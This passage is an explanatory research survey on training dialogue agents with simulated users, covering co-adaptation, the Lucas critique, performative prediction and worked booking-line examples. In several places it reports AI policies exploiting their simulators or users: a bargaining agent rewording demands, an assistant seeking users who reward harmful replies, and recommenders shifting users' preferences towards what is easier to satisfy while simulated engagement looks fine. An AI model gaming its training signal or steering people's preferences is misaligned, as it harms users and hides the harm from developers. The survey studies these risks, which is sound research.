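Researchers working with language-model agents have mostly tried to improve the single simulator that the agent trains with. Only Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator has beaten a role-played one in a trial with people. Phan and colleagues trained an agent with a purpose-built simulator and tested it on other simulators. Zeng and colleagues raised the simulated customer's temperature and then also tested their agent on other simulators. Bao and colleagues also tried to make practice harder, by masking replies, but this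 brought no clear benefit with the standard learning algorithm. Adversarial methods are also returning. *DIAL* (2025) uses them to make simulated users more realistic, and *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026) uses them to train agents that take the initiative in conversation.

The two trials that tested simulator-trained writing assistants with people, by Suh and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, did not vary the length of training, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy or the number of simulators. An experiment that varied these could look for over-optimisation directly by having people rate versions of the assistant saved at several stages of training. If over-optimisation appeared and adding a second simulator removed it, the researchers would still need to read the conversations to find out whether the second simulator had given the assistant practice it lacked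 or removed the reward for a trick that worked on the first.

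## When real users adapt to the system

Even a trial that tested an assistant at several stages of training would usually let each person use it only once. Regular users have time to learn what a system can do, and they may talk to it differently as a result. *Co-adaptation* means that users and a system change in response to each other. A simulated user normally has the same habits in its ten-thousandth conversation as in its first, so the transfer gap can change as real users change their behavior and the simulator does not.

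### Reacting and learning

Within one conversation, people react to what the system has just said. Experiments have found that people tend to pick up a computer's vocabulary and sentence structure, and children adjust the loudness of their speech to an animated character's. A simulator can reproduce such reactions because the state that determines its next move includes the system's earlier turns. *A Two-tier User Simulation Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Janarthanam and Lemon, 2009) describes a simulator that responds to the system's choice of words, as the simulated user in their broadband experiment did.

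What users learn from one conversation to the next is harder to simulate. A caller who finds on Monday that a booking line mishears long answers may keep answers short on Friday. Most training programs draw a new simulated user for every conversation, so a mistake in one call never affects a later one. A developer could give the simulator a memory of earlier calls, but fitting it would take recordings of the same people over time, and those would still show habits formed with the old system.

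### How much people change

*PAIR* (2026) and *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) appear to describe the same 14-day trial of an agent that offers emotional support. Participants used it about as often throughout, but their messages got 4.3% shorter each day, a drop of about 44% over the two weeks. A simulator fitted to first-day messages would write about 1.8 times as much per turn as the same people did at the end. Participants' average rating of the agent's helpfulness rose slightly, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second.

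The participants' explanations show why such a trend is hard to interpret. Nine of them described adapting their wording or approach. One cut openings to as few words as possible, another kept them short and waited for the agent's follow-up questions, and a third learned to name the emotion outright. But another participant shared less because the advice had become repetitive. So messages can get shorter because a user has become skilled or because they are losing interest. One woman could not tell whether the agent had improved or she had become better at using it.

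Users can also disclose more about themselves over successive sessions, as participants did in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of chatbots that personalise their replies. Participants also came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more competent and useful. Those perceptions rose in all the study's conditions, so repeated use probably contributed, regardless of any effect from personalisation.

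In a much larger group, most habits seem to have barely changed. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, used logs to follow about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot over six months of 2024. They split each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. Message complexity, judged by sentence length, rose by 6% to 10%, and task completion rose by 2% at most. The number of different purposes and subjects in users' chats fell by about 10% to 30%.

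Changes in the whole population were about three times as large as those in individuals, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. A simulator can therefore go out of date even if no individual user learns anything.

However, comparing quarters could miss fast learning. For someone active on 26 days or more, the first quarter covers about a week or longer. Hicke and Tomlinson cite a study by Zhu and colleagues, which found that people's wording habits form in their first three to five conversations. Averaging over a week would hide most of that change. The averages would also hide users who changed in opposite directions. The measure of task completion is also weak, because two human annotators agreed on only 62% of the conversations they both checked.

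Suh and colleagues and Naous and colleagues fine-tuned their simulators on WildChat. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that the mix of tasks and subjects in a larger release of WildChat was closer to that of Copilot's most active users than to that of its occasional users. A simulator fitted to WildChat may therefore give an assistant too little practice with occasional users.

### Simulators that learn too

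Chandramohan, Geist and colleagues (2012), in *Co-adaptation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, proposed a framework in which the simulated user also learns, so that it and the dialogue system gradually optimise their behaviour in response to each other. This replaces the assumption that users never change with the assumption that they change as an optimising program does. A simulated caller might learn to answer four questions at once because that ends the call sooner, but a real caller might hang up instead.

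In *Human-Machine Dialogue as a Stochastic Game*, Barlier, Pérolat and colleagues (2015) objected that the earlier framework optimises each side in turn and assumes that the other stays fixed for a while. When both sides keep learning, ordinary reinforcement learning may never settle, because each side is adapting to a partner that keeps changing. They therefore treated dialogue as a stochastic game, which extends the Markov decision process to several decision-makers, and looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

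They tested the idea on a game in which two programs question each other to guess each other's secret number, from 1 to 5. Up to 40% of utterances were misheard. An algorithm designed for such games learned to ask for confirmation more often as mishearing became more common. Q-learning, the method behind the flight-booking policies of 2005, did not learn to use confirmation, and its strategy never became stable.

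The game is purely competitive, which makes it easier to analyse than a booking call. Barlier and colleagues note that other games can have many equilibria. For example, a booking system could ask for everything at once or for one item at a time, and either works if callers expect it. Two programs trained together could settle on asking for everything at once even though real callers expect to give one item at a time. No people took part in the experiment, so it shows how programs can adapt to each other, not how people adapt to a program.

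### The Lucas critique

Economists faced a similar problem when they used models of past behaviour to predict the effects of new policies. The economist Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, described such models with the equation

y<sub>t+1</sub> = F(y<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>, θ, e<sub>t</sub>).

Here y is the state of the economy, x includes the government's policy, e is random variation and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To simulate a new policy, economists changed x and kept F and θ fixed. But F and θ summarise decisions people made with the old policy in mind, and they may decide differently under a new one.

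One of his examples concerns consumer spending. Suppose, using illustrative figures, that people spend 90% of the income they expect to last and save any temporary gain. If half of the variation in income is temporary, the data will show spending rising by 45 cents for every extra dollar of income. If a new policy makes all changes in income permanent, and people understand this, spending will rise by 90 cents per dollar. A model that kept the old estimate would predict half the true effect, however accurate its earlier forecasts had been.

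In dialogue, F corresponds to the simulated user, x to the system's turns, and θ includes the share of callers who answer an open question in full. If the recorded system often misheard long answers, its regular callers would have learned to keep answers short. Even if the recordings contained thousands of open questions, leaving no coverage gap, the estimate of that share would describe callers who had adapted to that system. A simulator could therefore predict held-out recordings very well but be wrong about callers who had used a better speech recogniser for a month.

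Lucas concluded that simulations with the economic models of the time could, in principle, give "no useful information" about the consequences of alternative policies. That conclusion is too strong for dialogue systems. People who use a new system once have had little chance to adapt to it, and Janarthanam and Lemon's broadband policy did better with such users than simulation had predicted. Some later econometricians have argued that the effect Lucas described is hard to find in real economic data. The assumption he criticized can fail, but measuring how badly it fails requires data on the same users over time.

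### The booking line with returning callers

The two-policy booking line can show how much adaptation would matter. As before, the open question earns 23p − 5 points, where p is the share of callers who give all the details at once, and asking item by item earns 13.0. The value of p is 0.9 in the simulator and 0.3 among first-time callers. The table assumes that callers' experience changes only p.

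| Callers who answer in full | Open question, with people | Compared with item by item | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, after losing trust | −2.7 | −15.7 | 18.4 |
| 30%, on first call | 1.9 | −11.1 | 13.8 |
| 60%, after some practice | 8.8 | −4.2 | 6.9 |
| 90%, after much practice | 15.7 | +2.7 | 0 |

If practice doubles p from 0.3 to 0.6, the transfer gap halves, but training still chose the wrong policy, because asking the open question is better only if p exceeds 18/23, or about 0.78. Even a large improvement in callers' behaviour may therefore not justify the policy. Adaptation can also close the gap entirely or, if callers lose trust, widen it.

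Callers also get worse results while they practice. Suppose p starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.1 with every call until it reaches 0.9. The open question does worse than asking item by item on each of the first five calls, for a total loss of 32.5 points. It gains 0.4 on the sixth call and 2.7 on each one after that, so the gains don't exceed the early loss until the eighteenth call. That might suit a travel agent who uses the line every day, but few people book restaurants by telephone that often.

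Average results can improve without any learning if dissatisfied callers leave. Of 100 first-time callers, 30 answer the open question in full and 70 fail. If half of those who fail never call again, 65 people remain. If they all behave as before, 46% of them will answer in full, and the open question's average will rise from 1.9 to 5.6. A developer who looked only at calls would think users were adapting, when 35 people had given up.

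### Stable and optimal points

A developer could refit the simulator regularly as callers change. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when such retraining converges. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that people produce when that model is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on an example z. There are two ways for a model to be "best":

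- A *stable point* is a model that has the lowest average loss on the data it gives rise to. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- An *optimal point* is a model whose average loss on its own data is at least as low as any other model's loss on *that* model's own data.

Repeated retraining fits a model, puts it to use, collects the new data and fits again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a single stable point if

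ε < γ/β.

The *sensitivity* ε limits how much people's behaviour changes when the model changes. If the parameters change by a distance d, the data shift by at most εd in earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that examples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The *strong convexity* γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, so a larger γ means the data determine the best model more precisely. The *smoothness* β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining reduces the distance to the stable point to at most εβ/γ of what it was.

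In the booking example, let θ be the simulator's estimate of p. A higher estimate leads the system to ask the open question more often, which gives callers more practice. Suppose the true share of full answers is 0.2 + 0.5θ. With half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.5, so retraining converges. Starting from 0.3, the estimate moves to 0.35, 0.375 and 0.3875, and approaches 0.4, where it matches the true share of full answers.

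This stable point is not optimal, because its average loss is 0.12 and an estimate of zero has a loss of only 0.10. With an estimate of zero, the system seldom asks the open question, so callers get little practice and only 20% can answer it in full. Their behaviour is then more uniform and easier to predict, which lowers the loss. "Optimal" here means having the lowest loss on the chosen measure, which may not be what is good for users.

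If ε is γ/β or more, retraining can fail to converge. In one of the paper's examples, people always do the opposite of what the model predicts, and retraining alternates between two predictions forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of the theorem's conditions fails. One condition is a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks generally don't have, so the theorem doesn't establish whether retraining a language-model simulator will converge.

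Perdomo and colleagues also assume that users always respond to a given model in the same way, whenever it is used. This fits people poorly, since callers who lost trust in last year's system may keep giving short answers to a better one.

The two ideas also apply to policies. Suppose callers have p = 0.3 while the system asks item by item, and reach p = 0.9 after long practice with the open question. Each policy is then the best one for the callers who are used to it, so both are stable. Asking item by item scores 13.0, and the open question scores 15.7. A developer who starts with item-by-item questions and retrains only on those callers will never discover that the open question would score higher once callers had practiced. If practice raises p only to 0.6, asking item by item is the only stable policy.

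### When adaptation does harm

Users can learn to exploit the policy, the reverse of a policy exploiting simulated users. Perdomo and colleagues simulate loan applicants who change details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score from the bank, without becoming more likely to repay. Customers of an online shop might similarly discover that a certain complaint always gets a refund. A simulated customer that plays an honest role never searches for such weaknesses, so a policy can score well in training and then do steadily worse with real customers as the trick spreads.

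A system can also change what people want. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied programs that choose which items to show a user. A program that maximises long-term engagement can increase it by shifting users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Williams and colleagues' assistant, by contrast, learned to find users who already rewarded harmful replies.

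The experiment represents preferences as directions on a circle. Users start near 130 degrees, but they choose more predictably around 80 and 270 degrees, where a recommender can get more engagement from them. Their preferences drift towards the available items they expect to find satisfying. The team compared a short-sighted policy, which maximises engagement one step at a time, with policies trained by reinforcement learning to maximise total long-run engagement.

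| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted | Long-run | Long-run, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences they would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run policy got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that had almost no value by their original preferences. The penalised policy, whose reward included all three measures, mostly avoided this shift but lost some engagement. The short-sighted policy also shifted users' preferences, though less, so an incentive to plan ahead makes the problem worse but isn't necessary for it.

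In a further test, Carroll and colleagues trained the long-run policy on a user model fitted to recorded choices, as a real developer would have to. The policy's engagement was 6.49 with the learned model and 6.40 with the "true" users, so there was hardly any transfer gap. But when judged by the preferences users would have had with random recommendations, the policy scored 1.48 with the learned model and −1.83 with the "true" users. A developer who compared only engagement in simulation with engagement in use would have concluded that the simulator was accurate and missed the harm.

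All the users in this experiment were simulated, including the "true" ones, and the team deliberately chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive. The results show how a policy could shift people's preferences without being noticed, but not how often real recommenders do so. People can also disagree about which shifts are bad. Tastes change anyway, and a music service that helps someone learn to enjoy jazz hasn't obviously harmed anyone. Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations as a rough proxy for natural change and accept that their penalty will also discourage some harmless shifts.

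### Where the comparison with a fixed simulator breaks down

A policy can keep exploiting a fixed simulator with the same trick because the simulator cannot learn. Lewis and colleagues' bargaining agent could repeat a demand in new words, and its simulated partner would give in as readily in the last negotiation as in the first. A person who had met the agent before might refuse sooner or start with a more extreme demand, so a trick that exploits people can stop working. But people can also get used to bad behaviour, or leave, and then the damage lasts even if a developer later corrects the policy.

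A fixed simulator also has one safety advantage. If each training conversation starts with a new user and the reward stops at the end, the policy gets no reward for changing how someone will behave next week, though it may still do so by accident. Developers create a direct incentive when they reward results over many conversations with the same person, such as how long a customer keeps a subscription. A simulator that remembers earlier conversations would make training more realistic, but combined with a long-run reward, it would also let the policy learn to change its users' behaviour.

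Trials in which people have a single conversation can't show how users change over time. The participants in Suh and colleagues' trial could say which reply they preferred, but not whether they would write better requests after a month or come to rely on the assistant too much. Researchers are starting to study these longer-term effects. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) examines how people's reasons for using AI relate to problematic use one year later, and reviews earlier work in which the long-term consequences differed from what users first reported.

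However, repeated use alone doesn't show who adapted. In Gašić and colleagues' experiment, people made an average of almost 12 calls each to a system that was learning, so they had time to learn too. To tell whether users adapt, researchers could randomly assign people to one of two policies and keep both policies unchanged for several weeks. They would record who stopped using the system, then switch half of each group to the other policy and bring in some first-time users. If experienced users who kept the same policy did better on it than newcomers, even after accounting for dropouts, the users would have adapted. If those who switched also did worse than newcomers on their new policy, they would have learned habits that suited only their old one.
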